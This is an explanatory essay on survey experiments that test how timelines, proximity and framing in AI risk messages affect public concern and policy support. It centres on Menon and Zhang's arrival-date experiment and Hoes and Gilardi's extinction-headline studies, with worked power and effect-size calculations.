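# Survey Experiments on Timelines, Local Effects and Personal Stakes in AI Risk Messages

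## What the experiments vary and how their results are measured

In survey experiments on AI risk messages, academics and campaign groups write two or more versions of a warning about artificial intelligence, show each version to a different group of people and compare the groups' answers. Since 2023 several of these studies have tested whether people worry more about AI, and back more government action on it, if the danger seems close to them. The dangers range from lost jobs to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some messages concern transformative AI, meaning AI able to do most human work or to change society on a comparable scale.

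The technical term for closeness is psychological distance, which means how far off a risk feels to a person in time, place, social connection or likelihood. Layoffs next spring at the reader's employer are near in all four ways. An AI takeover at the end of the century, which may never happen, is far off in time and likelihood.

The expectation that nearness matters draws on climate messaging research and on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant things more abstractly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make a related case about how to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. They note that people remember information better when they can connect it to themselves (the self-reference effect) and judge an event more likely when an example comes easily to mind (the availability heuristic). A parent can picture a chatbot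 harming a teenager, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues add that reminders of death make people defensive, and that most people underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very fast AI progress feel unrealistic to them. If so, an earlier date could make a warning less believable, contrary to the general expectation about nearness.

### What the messages change

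A proximity manipulation changes a message to present the same risk as nearer in time or place, or as more personal in its consequences. The simplest manipulation is to state an earlier date, such as 2028 instead of 2050. A message can also name the reader's town instead of the whole country, or describe a consequence for the reader by saying "your job" instead of "jobs".

Researchers and campaigners often treat concreteness as another way to bring a risk closer. A concrete message describes a particular harm, such as an insurer replacing its claims staff with software, while an abstract one mentions only economic disruption. Concreteness fits the definition only loosely, since a writer can describe a harm in 2090 in detail.

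A date is easy to vary alone. Take these two invented messages:

> Experts expect AI that can do most office work to arrive by 2028. Many office workers will then lose their jobs.

> Experts expect AI that can do most office work to arrive by 2050. Many office workers will then lose their jobs.

In some experiments, people read versions of a message that differ only in the year. If those who read a 2028 version worry more than the others, for example, the year made the difference. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang used this kind of design with the years 2026, 2030 and 2060, in an experiment that UC Merced (2025) summarised.

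Now compare "AI could cause human extinction" with "AI could cost people their jobs". Extinction is far more severe. Readers may also place it further in the future and think it less likely, and most of them will have met it only in films, while they may know someone who has lost a job to software. Suppose the job message produces more worry. The cause could be the date, the severity, the likelihood, the familiarity or some mixture, and the experiment cannot separate them. This is a bundled treatment: a message that changes several things at once, so that nobody can credit its effect to any one of them. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) treats the problem formally under the name "feature bundling bias". In words:

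observed difference = effect of the feature of interest + effect of whatever changed along with it

Random assignment does not remove the second term, as Ben-Michael and Branson (2026) explain in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*. It balances the people in each group, but the problem here is in the texts. A campaigner can still use a bundled comparison to learn which of two finished leaflets works better on the people in the study. She doesn't learn whether nearness was the reason, so the result gives her little guidance for writing a third.

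Even the two messages about office work can change beliefs about more than timing. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed that readers who learn one fact about a scenario revise their beliefs about others. For example, calling an imaginary country "a democracy" changed people's beliefs about where it was. Similarly, someone who reads "2028" might infer that experts are more confident, that governments have no time to respond, or that the writer is an alarmist. Stating the other details in every version helps, but mostly with beliefs about those details. Dafoe and colleagues therefore recommend asking participants about beliefs that the manipulation should not have changed, to check whether they changed anyway.

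Ben-Michael and Branson describe a tension between closely matched texts, which isolate one attribute, and texts that resemble what people encounter outside a survey, where attributes occur together. For example, two sentences that differ only in one number are good for testing the effect of a date, but they don't closely resemble a campaign advert.

### How an experiment measures change

In random assignment, chance decides which version each participant reads. Participants who see a given message form a treatment arm, and those who see no message, or an unrelated one, form the control group. With enough people, the groups will be similar on average in age, politics and prior worry about AI. A difference in their answers then reflects the difference in what they read, plus some random noise, according to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*.

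An ordinary survey can't show that feeling closer to a danger makes people more willing to act. *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation* reports that surveys consistently find more willingness among people who feel closer to climate damage, while experiments that change the distance give mixed results. Perhaps the surveys find this link because people who already care come to see the danger as close.

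A study that asks people whether a message changed their minds also needs a control group. In a pilot by Wilson, participants spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79% then reported increased concern. But someone who has just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and few people remember exactly how worried they were beforehand. It is safer to ask the treatment and control groups how worried they are now and compare their average answers.

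Two further precautions are preregistration and manipulation checks. Preregistration means researchers publish their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before they see the data. Without it, they can test many outcomes and report only those that showed an effect. With ten unrelated outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. A manipulation check is a question that tests whether participants took in the intended difference, for example whether the risk felt closer. If people who read "2028" expect the change no sooner than people who read "2050", finding no effect is not evidence about whether timelines matter.

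### Concern, policy support and willingness to act

The studies measure three kinds of outcome. Concern is how worried people say they are. Policy support is stated agreement with a government measure, such as regulation, retraining or a pause in AI development. Willingness to act is whether people say they would do something, such as sign a petition or write to a representative, or whether they actually do it. Observed action is the more demanding test, because people can easily say they would write a letter and then not write it.

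Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) caution in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. The three outcomes therefore can't be assumed to form a sequence from worry to action. Someone can worry a great deal about losing her job to AI and still doubt that a government retraining scheme would help her.

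Which intervention works best can depend on the outcome measured. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Reducing psychological distance raised belief in climate change the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. No intervention led people to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and the one that reduced psychological distance appeared to lower the number planted. It was also among the more time-consuming interventions, so some participants may have run out of patience.

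### Why a ranking is a different kind of evidence

Campaign groups often test messages by asking people which they prefer. In MaxDiff, people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from small sets, and the analyst turns the picks into an overall ranking. Such methods are good at separating messages that would get similar scores on a rating scale. But a ranking doesn't show whether any of the messages work. Suppose three messages raise concern by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 points, and three others change it by 0, −0.1 and −0.2. Both sets could produce the same ranking, although only the messages in the first set raise concern. Existential risk ranked last among the themes in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test, but it may still raise concern. People are also imperfect judges of persuasion, so the message they call most compelling may not be the one that shifts their answers most.

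Dial tests are similarly limited because they record reactions to a message but can't show what the same people would have thought without hearing it. Participants turn a dial to show approval or disapproval moment by moment as they listen, which helps a writer find the sentence where an audience loses interest. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests, held in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, and reports no control group.

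### How large is an effect?

Suppose a control group rates its concern about AI at 3.10 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and a group that read a warning averages 3.38. The difference is 0.28 points, or 7% of the scale's 4-point range (0.28 / 4). This does not mean that 7% more people are worried. The average would rise by the same amount if 28 of every 100 people moved up one step and everyone else stayed put.

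Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SDs). An SD measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. To express an effect in SDs, researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the SD. If we assume an SD of 1.1 points here, the effect is 0.28 / 1.1, or about 0.25 SDs. With an SD of 0.8 points, the same rise would be 0.35 SDs.

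The size of an effect also depends on the comparison group. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story with an AI system about a delay in their own medical care caused by cuts to science funding. The issue then felt 0.80 SDs closer to them than to people who had used the system to write about something unrelated, and 0.36 SDs closer than to people who had read an expert-written story about science funding. The second difference is smaller presumably because the expert story also made the issue feel closer.

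### What "no significant effect" means

Every study is too small to reliably detect some effects. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. By the convention set out in J-PAL's *Power calculations*, "usually" means 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none.

The arithmetic, which follows Bloom (1995), starts from what would happen if researchers ran the same study many times. The estimated difference would bounce around the true one, and for two groups of n people the typical size of that bounce, the standard error, is √(2/n) SDs. An estimate counts as significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of the repeats to clear that bar, the true effect has to sit another 0.84 standard errors above it. Adding 1.96 and 0.84 gives 2.8, the multiplier in the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope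 power calcs*, so:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n) SDs

With 1,000 people in each group, √(2/1,000) is about 0.045, and the minimum detectable effect is about 0.13 SDs. The results for other group sizes follow, again assuming a spread of 1.1 points on the 1 to 5 scale.

| People in each group | Minimum detectable effect (SDs) | Same effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
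| 250 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 2,500 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Extra arms also require more people. A sample of 1,000 split four ways leaves 250 in each group, only just enough to detect the 0.28-point rise in the example.

A strong manipulation can still have an effect so small that detecting it takes a very large sample. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) varied how far away in time an activity was. Participants clearly noticed, since the manipulation check shifted by 0.98 SDs, but their tendency to think abstractly shifted by only 0.08 SDs. The researchers calculated that a two-group experiment would need 4,927 people to detect an effect of that size with 80% power. The formula gives almost the same number.

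"No significant effect" therefore means that the data are compatible with zero, but they are also compatible with other values, and the 95% confidence interval shows roughly which. If two studies both estimate an effect of 0.03 SDs, the one with 1,000 people per group has an interval from about −0.06 to 0.12, which is compatible with a small effect at most. The one with 100 per group has an interval from about −0.25 to 0.31, which is compatible with much larger effects in either direction.

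In the science-funding experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, writing the personal story raised support for science funding by 0.16 SDs compared with reading the expert's story, which was significant, and by 0.10 SDs compared with unrelated writing, which was not. This difference in significance doesn't show that the story worked in one comparison and failed in the other, because the interval for the smaller estimate ran from −0.05 to 0.24 and so included 0.16. With about 340 people in each group, the minimum detectable effect was roughly 0.22 SDs, and a study of this size would miss a true effect of 0.10 more often than not.

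## Telling people that transformative AI will arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon, of UC Merced, and Baobao Zhang, of Syracuse University, tested whether an earlier date makes a warning about AI more worrying. They told one group of Americans that people would start losing their jobs to AI in 2026, another group 2030 and a third 2060. According to the abstract of their article in *The Journal of Politics*, reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for policies to soften it.

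### What participants read and answered

The study randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups each read a short passage with a different arrival year for "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the control group received no timeline. According to UC Merced's news release *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the passages cited experts as saying that progress in robotics and machine learning could put many kinds of jobs at risk, including nursing, teaching, clerical legal work and software engineering.

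The three dates were about 2, 6 and 36 years away. A 40-year-old reader would be 42, 46 or 76 when transformative AI arrived, so in the 2060 vignette the danger came after her likely retirement. The date therefore changed her personal stake as well as how far away the danger was. If nearness matters, a forecast of job loss is a good way to detect its effect.

After reading, participants estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's jobs. They reported how confident they were in those estimates and how worried they were about job loss. They also gave their views on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), funding for job retraining, limits on automation and more funding for AI research. The survey included no petition, letter or other measure of willingness to act.

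With four groups, researchers can make two kinds of comparison. Comparing a vignette group with the control group measures the effect of the whole warning, so it can't separate the effect of the date from that of the experts or the list of threatened professions. Comparing the 2026 group with the 2060 group comes much closer to isolating the effect of the date, because the year is the planned difference between the texts.

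### What moved and what did not

| Outcome | Type | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected date of automation | Belief | Slightly earlier after reading about AI, with no dramatic revision |
| Worry about job loss | Concern | Higher in the three vignette groups combined; of the single groups, only 2060 showed a significant rise |
| Basic income, retraining, limits on automation | Policy support | No general increase with shorter timelines, and none in the three groups combined |
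| Funding for AI research | Policy support | Essentially unchanged |

Menon and Zhang pooled the three vignette groups and compared them with the control group. People who had read a warning about AI and jobs, whatever year it contained, were slightly more concerned about technological unemployment, but their policy preferences were no different. Zhang had already seen this lack of effect on support for government action in experiments on workplace automation, which the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) summarised.

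The news release is confusing on the main point. Near the top, UC Merced states that shorter timelines made respondents "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs. Further down, it reports that people who expected imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than people with distant dates, and that only the 2060 vignette significantly raised worry. The abstract agrees with the later statements but not the first, and it is the better guide because the researchers wrote it themselves.

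According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, the question was about job loss within the next decade, which from March 2024 means up to 2034. The 2060 result is odd because readers who took the forecasts literally had reason to worry more about that decade if they saw the 2026 forecast and less if they saw the 2060 one, yet the reported pattern is the opposite.

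This result could be due to chance. Menon and Zhang measured at least eight outcomes, and each of the three vignettes can be compared with the control group on each one, giving at least 24 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 24 would be significant even if the vignettes had no effect (24 × 0.05 = 1.2).

All three vignettes may also have raised worry by roughly the same small amount, with only one crossing the threshold for significance. With 610 people in each vignette group and in the control group, the estimate for a single vignette must be about 0.11 SDs to count as significant. Pooling the three vignette groups, 1,830 people in total, lowers the threshold to about 0.09 SDs. Suppose the estimates were 0.07 SDs for 2026, 0.09 for 2030 and 0.14 for 2060. These invented figures would reproduce the published pattern, in which the average (here 0.10) and the 2060 estimate are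 significant but the other two are not. The gap between 2060 and 2026 would be only 0.07 SDs, below the 0.11 required for significance, so the results would not show that a distant date worries people more than a near one.

### How large an effect the study could have missed

The abstract and the release contain no coefficients, but the size of the sample limits what the null results can mean. With 610 people in each group, the formula from the previous section gives:

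minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2/610) ≈ 0.16 SDs

On a scale from 1 to 5 with an assumed standard deviation of 1.1 points, that is about 0.18 points. For a yes-or-no question that half the control group answers yes, it is about 8 percentage points. The pooled comparison can detect a somewhat smaller effect, 0.13 SDs, because it uses all participants. Adjusting for characteristics such as age and party could lower both figures a little.

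A non-significant estimate in this study must lie within about 0.11 SDs of zero, and its confidence interval extends another 0.11 SDs on either side. A null result therefore rules out a true effect larger than about 0.22 SDs. If the estimate was close to zero, it rules out anything much above 0.11 SDs. On the yes-or-no question, the experiment is incompatible with a near date raising support for basic income from 50% to 65%, but it may well be compatible with a rise to 53%.

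Effects that small are common in this kind of research. The best climate intervention that Vlasceanu and colleagues tested raised policy support by 2.6 points, which would be about 0.10 SDs if we assume that answers had a standard deviation of 25 points. An experiment with 610 people per group would detect an effect of 0.10 SDs only about 40% of the time. Menon and Zhang's data are therefore strong evidence against a large effect of an early date on public opinion, but only weak evidence against a small one.

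### Did readers believe the date?

The questions about when AI would automate jobs serve as a rough manipulation check. UC Merced reports that the shorter timelines did not meaningfully change when respondents expected job losses, and quotes Menon and Zhang calling Americans' beliefs about automation risks "stubborn".

Because expectations changed so little, the other null results are weak evidence of how much people would worry if they truly expected to lose their jobs sooner. Someone who expects AI to automate her job in 2045, and who moves a tenth of the way towards any date she reads, would expect 2043 after the 2026 vignette and 2046 or 2047 after the 2060 vignette. The dates in the vignettes are 34 years apart, but her resulting expectations would differ by only about three and a half years. Suppose that truly believing in 2026 instead of 2060 would raise worry by half an SD, a large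 effect. If worry moved in proportion to expectations, the effect in the experiment would be a tenth of that, 0.05 SDs, and the experiment would detect it about one time in seven.

The check is imperfect because the arrival of an AI system and the loss of a particular job are separate events. A nurse could believe that transformative AI will arrive in 2026 but think the date has no bearing on her job, because she expects her hospital to take twenty years to adopt it.

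The study supports the conclusion that one short passage with an early date has little effect. It does not test what would happen if people came to believe the date. *AI labor politics* goes further when it cites the experiment, along with Zhang's earlier work, for the claim that AI does not produce a "rage against the machine". For a worker, seeing software take over a colleague's duties is a far stronger treatment than reading a paragraph in a survey.

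### The credibility explanation

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have raised worry because it seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. This is plausible and fits Trippenbach and colleagues' point that forecasts of very fast AI progress feel unrealistic to most people. But UC Merced notes that the experiment did not examine the credibility of expert forecasts, so it did not test this explanation.

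The explanation accounts more easily for the weak effect of the 2026 vignette than for the rise in worry after the 2060 vignette. People ignore a date they don't believe, but a reader who finds 2060 credible should conclude that her job is safe for decades. For the explanation to work, the date must affect how seriously she takes the rest of the message. Perhaps an unlikely year makes the whole warning look like hype, while a cautious estimate makes the experts seem sober and their list of threatened professions worth worrying about. Dafoe and colleagues warned about this kind of side inference.

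Some outside evidence makes 2026 look less credible than 2060. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reported on a survey of 2,778 authors who had presented at leading AI conferences. Since 2047 is 13 years before 2060 but 21 years after 2026, anyone who knew roughly what AI researchers thought would have found 2060 more plausible. But few members of the public follow such surveys, so this is at most a partial explanation.

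Survey evidence, however, suggests that most Americans would probably not find 2026 absurd. Sentience Institute's *Public Opinion on AI Safety* presents a nationally representative US survey from 2023, in which the median respondent expected AI to have "general intelligence" in two years and to reach human level in five. About half of Americans therefore already expected general intelligence by 2025, a year before the earliest date in Menon and Zhang's experiment. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) describes such expectations as surprisingly short and getting shorter.

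The two findings can be reconciled if people believe in the technology but doubt the job losses. "General intelligence" is a loose term, and many respondents applied such terms generously. In the same 2023 survey, 20% thought that some AIs were already sentient. It is easy to accept that clever machines are two years away, but the claim that they will replace teachers and nurses by then conflicts with what people see at work every day. If so, the near forecast had a credibility problem because of its claim about jobs, and an early date for AI itself would not necessarily have the same problem.

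To test whether a forecast's effect on worry depends on its credibility, researchers have to vary credibility directly. They could randomly attribute each date either to a panel of forecasters with a good record or to the head of a company that sells AI, and check whether the early date raises worry more when it comes from the panel. Comparing only the people who say they believed the forecast would lose the benefit of random assignment, because those who believe a 2026 forecast may differ from those who believe a 2060 forecast, for instance in how much they already worry about AI.

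Such a test would need about 4,900 people, twice as many as Menon and Zhang had, to detect a gap of 0.16 SDs between the effect of the date with a good source and its effect with a poor one. Two dates and two sources make four groups, each of about 1,225 people. The groups must be this large because the gap is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is √(4/n) instead of the √(2/n) for a single difference, where n is the number of people in each group.

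### From jobs to catastrophe

Menon and Zhang's message concerned unemployment, so campaigners who warn about extinction or loss of control should be careful about applying the result to their own case. Dates may matter less for catastrophe. A worker who will retire in 2045 has little to fear for her own job from automation in 2060, but a parent who doesn't expect to be alive in 2060 may still be horrified by a catastrophe in that year. Moving the catastrophe to 2030 might therefore add less to her worry than moving a layoff forward would.

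But there are also reasons to expect the opposite. People have plenty of evidence about their own jobs, which limits how much a survey vignette can change their expectations. They have no comparable evidence about an AI takeover, so an expert's date could influence them more. They could also be more likely to disbelieve it, and a very early date might add to their disbelief because a takeover already sounds like a film plot. The 2024 data can't show which of these tendencies is stronger.

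The policies also differ. A basic income and retraining would help people after they lose their jobs, and some people oppose both for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the cost. Policies against catastrophe aim to prevent it, for example by pausing development of the most powerful systems. An early date is a direct argument for a pause, because a preventive measure is useless if it comes too late. The argument for retraining depends less on the date. Limits on automation come closest to a preventive measure among Menon and Zhang's outcomes, and shorter timelines did not generally increase support for those either.

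### Now that 2026 has come

Nobody can repeat the experiment with its original dates. In December 2026, vignettes set the same number of years ahead would use 2028, 2032 and 2062. The results could differ from those of March 2024 for several reasons, not all of which would change them in the same direction.

Near dates now have more expert backing. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier arrival, and some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI laboratories, expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years. Saying today that experts predict 2028 is therefore less eccentric than saying in 2024 that they predicted 2026. If messages with near dates were weaker because they lacked credibility, they should now do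 better.

Public expectations of the technology have probably changed less than one might think. In autumn 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Want Regulation or Prohibition of Superhuman AI* reports that 49% of them expected expert-level AI within two years. In the 2023 survey, the median answer for general intelligence was also two years. The wording differs, so the two figures can't establish a trend, but they suggest that many Americans put advanced AI about two years away whenever someone asks. If so, they learn little from a vignette with a date two years off.

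More people have direct experience of AI at work than in 2024, and this may matter more than any forecast. For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The average was 25% among those who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not. Among users, an extra ten hours a week with the tools was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even when the researchers compared people of similar backgrounds in the same broad occupation. Hartley and colleagues take this as a sign that workers learn what AI can do by using it. But the survey did not randomise AI use, so part of the link could come from frightened workers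 practising with AI to protect themselves.

A repeat of the experiment would also have to account for the wide spread of views behind the 20% average. Among workers who did not use AI in their jobs, 53% put their risk below 5%, as did 40% of users. A forecast for 2028 contradicts what these people believe, but confirms the fears of someone who already puts her risk at 60%. Even if the average effect were near zero, one group could have changed its views while the other did not, and 610 people per arm is too few to detect this reliably.

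People can now compare the 2026 forecast with what happened. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on job postings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to it. Someone who remembers a warning about 2026 and still has her job may discount the next warning, even if AI systems have become as capable as the experts predicted. A repeat of the experiment could ask participants whether they recall earlier forecasts and how those turned out. That question would have to come after the other outcomes are measured, because it might affect participants' answers. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that a single survey cannot track how anyone's views change. ScienceBlog reports that they suggest surveying the same people over time and studying reactions to specific AI systems instead of abstract forecasts.

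### Later experiments

Menon and Zhang's study still appears to be the only published experiment that randomly assigns people different arrival dates for AI. Researchers have since registered several experiments on AI and work, but those with public designs vary the effects of AI that they describe rather than its arrival date. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos: one explaining how technology can replace workers, one explaining how it can make them more productive, or one on an unrelated economics topic. They measure support for AI regulation and whether participants opt in to upskilling, a kind of observed action that Menon and Zhang's experiment did not measure.

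*Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* (Betai and Chen, 2025) is a larger registered experiment with 3,500 to 4,000 online workers, mainly in low- and middle-income countries. It assigns them to one of six short lessons about AI or to a control group. One lesson covers job disruption and another job opportunities, so the experiment can test whether bad news about work affects support for regulation and redistribution more than good news does.

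The closest candidate for a second test of timelines is *Anticipating AI*, a study registered by Fossett (2026) and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, Harvard Business School and Northwestern. It examines how beliefs about technological progress affect people's decisions about learning. The study could change those beliefs by giving people different forecasts, but the team is keeping the treatments and outcomes confidential so that participants don't find out about them before the study is complete.

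## Headlines about extinction compared with headlines about present harms

Unlike Menon and Zhang, who changed only the date of the danger, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) compared different dangers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three preregistered experiments with a total of 10,800 people, the two University of Zurich political scientists showed some participants headlines about AI threatening humanity and others headlines about harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. The extinction headlines made people more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently make present harms seem less serious.

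### The worry about distraction

The experiments test the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. Critics often made this claim in 2023, after AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) warned that focusing on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and AI researchers from problems such as mass surveillance and disinformation. Techdirt reported a complaint by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that the hype in an open letter on AI risk "makes it harder to tackle real, occurring AI harms", though he has since said he was wrong about distraction.

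One psychological argument for the hypothesis is Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", which implies that people who fear extinction should worry less about biased hiring software. But it is just as easy to imagine that someone who becomes frightened of AI for one reason is readier to believe other bad things about it.

### How the experiments worked

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group on the existential risks of AI, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The two kinds of risk correspond to rival narratives that Gilardi and four co-authors described in an article summarised in the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024).

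The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*. Without this step, readers could have reacted to the style instead of the subject if the extinction headlines came mostly from tabloids and the bias headlines from broadsheets.

| Study | Date | Participants | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability |
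| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood, impact |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability, likelihood, impact |

All participants came from Prolific, an online panel of paid volunteers. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for ideology and gender, but the samples may still be unrepresentative in other respects, such as education or familiarity with AI.

For the capability question in Study 1, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. This wording combines two questions, so someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't has no clear way to answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem and split the question for Study 2. Participants rated how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened, both on scales from 1 to 10. Study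 3 included the capability, likelihood and impact questions, with capability on both a 1 to 5 and a 1 to 10 scale.

Hoes and Gilardi describe their findings in terms of "concern", but their questions measured beliefs about what AI can do, what it will do and how much that would matter, not how worried people were. A person can be certain that deepfakes will spread and not be very troubled by them.

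### Did the headlines make catastrophe more believable?

The extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on the 1 to 5 scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3. These effects are 6% to 7% of the scale's range, or about a quarter of a standard deviation if the standard deviation was 1.1 points. If an early date had raised worry that much, Menon and Zhang's experiment would almost certainly have detected it.

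On the 1 to 10 scale in Study 3, the rise was 0.31 points, with a P value of 0.04. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and values below 0.05 usually count as significant. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, enough to expect three or four false positives, so they also report P values adjusted for the number of tests. The adjusted value for this result is 0.25, far from significant, while both results on the 1 to 5 scale remain significant after adjustment.

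The results on the two scales are compatible, however. A rise of 0.25 points on a scale with a 4-point range corresponds to 0.56 points on one with a 9-point range. The estimate from the longer scale is less certain. Its unadjusted P value implies a standard error of about 0.15 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.61, which includes 0.56.

Capability is also the only measure of existential risk for which the main text reports effects. Studies 2 and 3 asked how likely a catastrophe was within ten years and how significant it would be, but the main text doesn't estimate how the headlines changed those answers. Readers may therefore have come to see AI as more powerful without expecting a catastrophe any sooner. Some participants may also have repeated what they had just read, since five headlines on AI as a threat to humanity make it fairly obvious which answer fits.

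### Did present harms seem less serious?

If extinction headlines distract people, ratings of present harms should fall after people read them. These are the effects that Hoes and Gilardi report:

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
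| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, but only the first is statistically significant at the 5% level after adjustment. The one negative estimate, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in Study 2, is the largest in absolute size, and its adjusted P value is just above 0.05.

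The adjustment is a poor reason to dismiss that fall, because Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no effect, and a stricter threshold makes that conclusion easier to reach. A better reason for doubt is that in Study 3, more people answered the same question and the result was a small, non-significant rise.

Taken alone, Study 3 is incompatible with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on either question, or 2% of the scale's range. A P value of 0.45 puts the estimate of 0.11 points about 0.76 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.145 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −0.17 to 0.39, which excludes a fall of 0.42. The same calculation for likelihood gives an interval from about −0.18 to 0.32.

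For perceived impact, the two studies' estimates of −0.42 and 0.11 average about −0.16, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to 0.05, so a small fall remains possible. Contrast could plausibly explain such a fall, since a biased loan decision may look minor after five headlines about human extinction. Contrast would lower ratings of how much a present harm matters without making it seem less likely. This is consistent with Study 2, where perceived likelihood rose while perceived impact fell.

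Study 3 also differed from Study 2 in its sample and procedure. Half of Study 2's participants were British, whereas all of Study 3's were American. In Study 2, each person rated one randomly chosen statement about existential risk and one about present harms, but in Study 3 everyone rated all the statements in random order. The control group in Study 3 therefore often read several statements about catastrophe before rating a present harm, which could have produced some of the same contrast and hidden a difference between the groups.

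The results on capability lean towards spillover, where a warning about one danger makes others more believable. A later survey suggests why this might happen. For *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 AI concerns, from deepfakes to superintelligence. People who worried more about any one concern tended to worry more about every other, and a single general factor explained about half of the variation in the answers. Hoes and Gilardi found that existential and immediate risks formed two separate factors, which is compatible with this result because two distinct groups of beliefs can still rise and fall together. These findings are only correlations, so the experiments are better evidence on whether a warning about one risk spills over to another, and they show at most a small effect.

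### A high rating and a large effect

Hoes and Gilardi found that participants in Study 3 rated present harms well above existential risks on both capability and likelihood. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* put this result in its title and quoted Gilardi saying that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. The ratings do not support the separate claim that messages about present harms work better, though a campaigner could easily draw that conclusion from them.

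The ratings of people who saw no headlines cannot show how much a headline would change them. Suppose this control group rates the likelihood of present harms at 7 out of 10 on average and the likelihood of extinction at 4. If headlines about present harms raise the present-harms rating to 7.2, and headlines about extinction raise the extinction rating to 4.6, then the extinction headlines have three times the effect, even though people find present harms far more likely.

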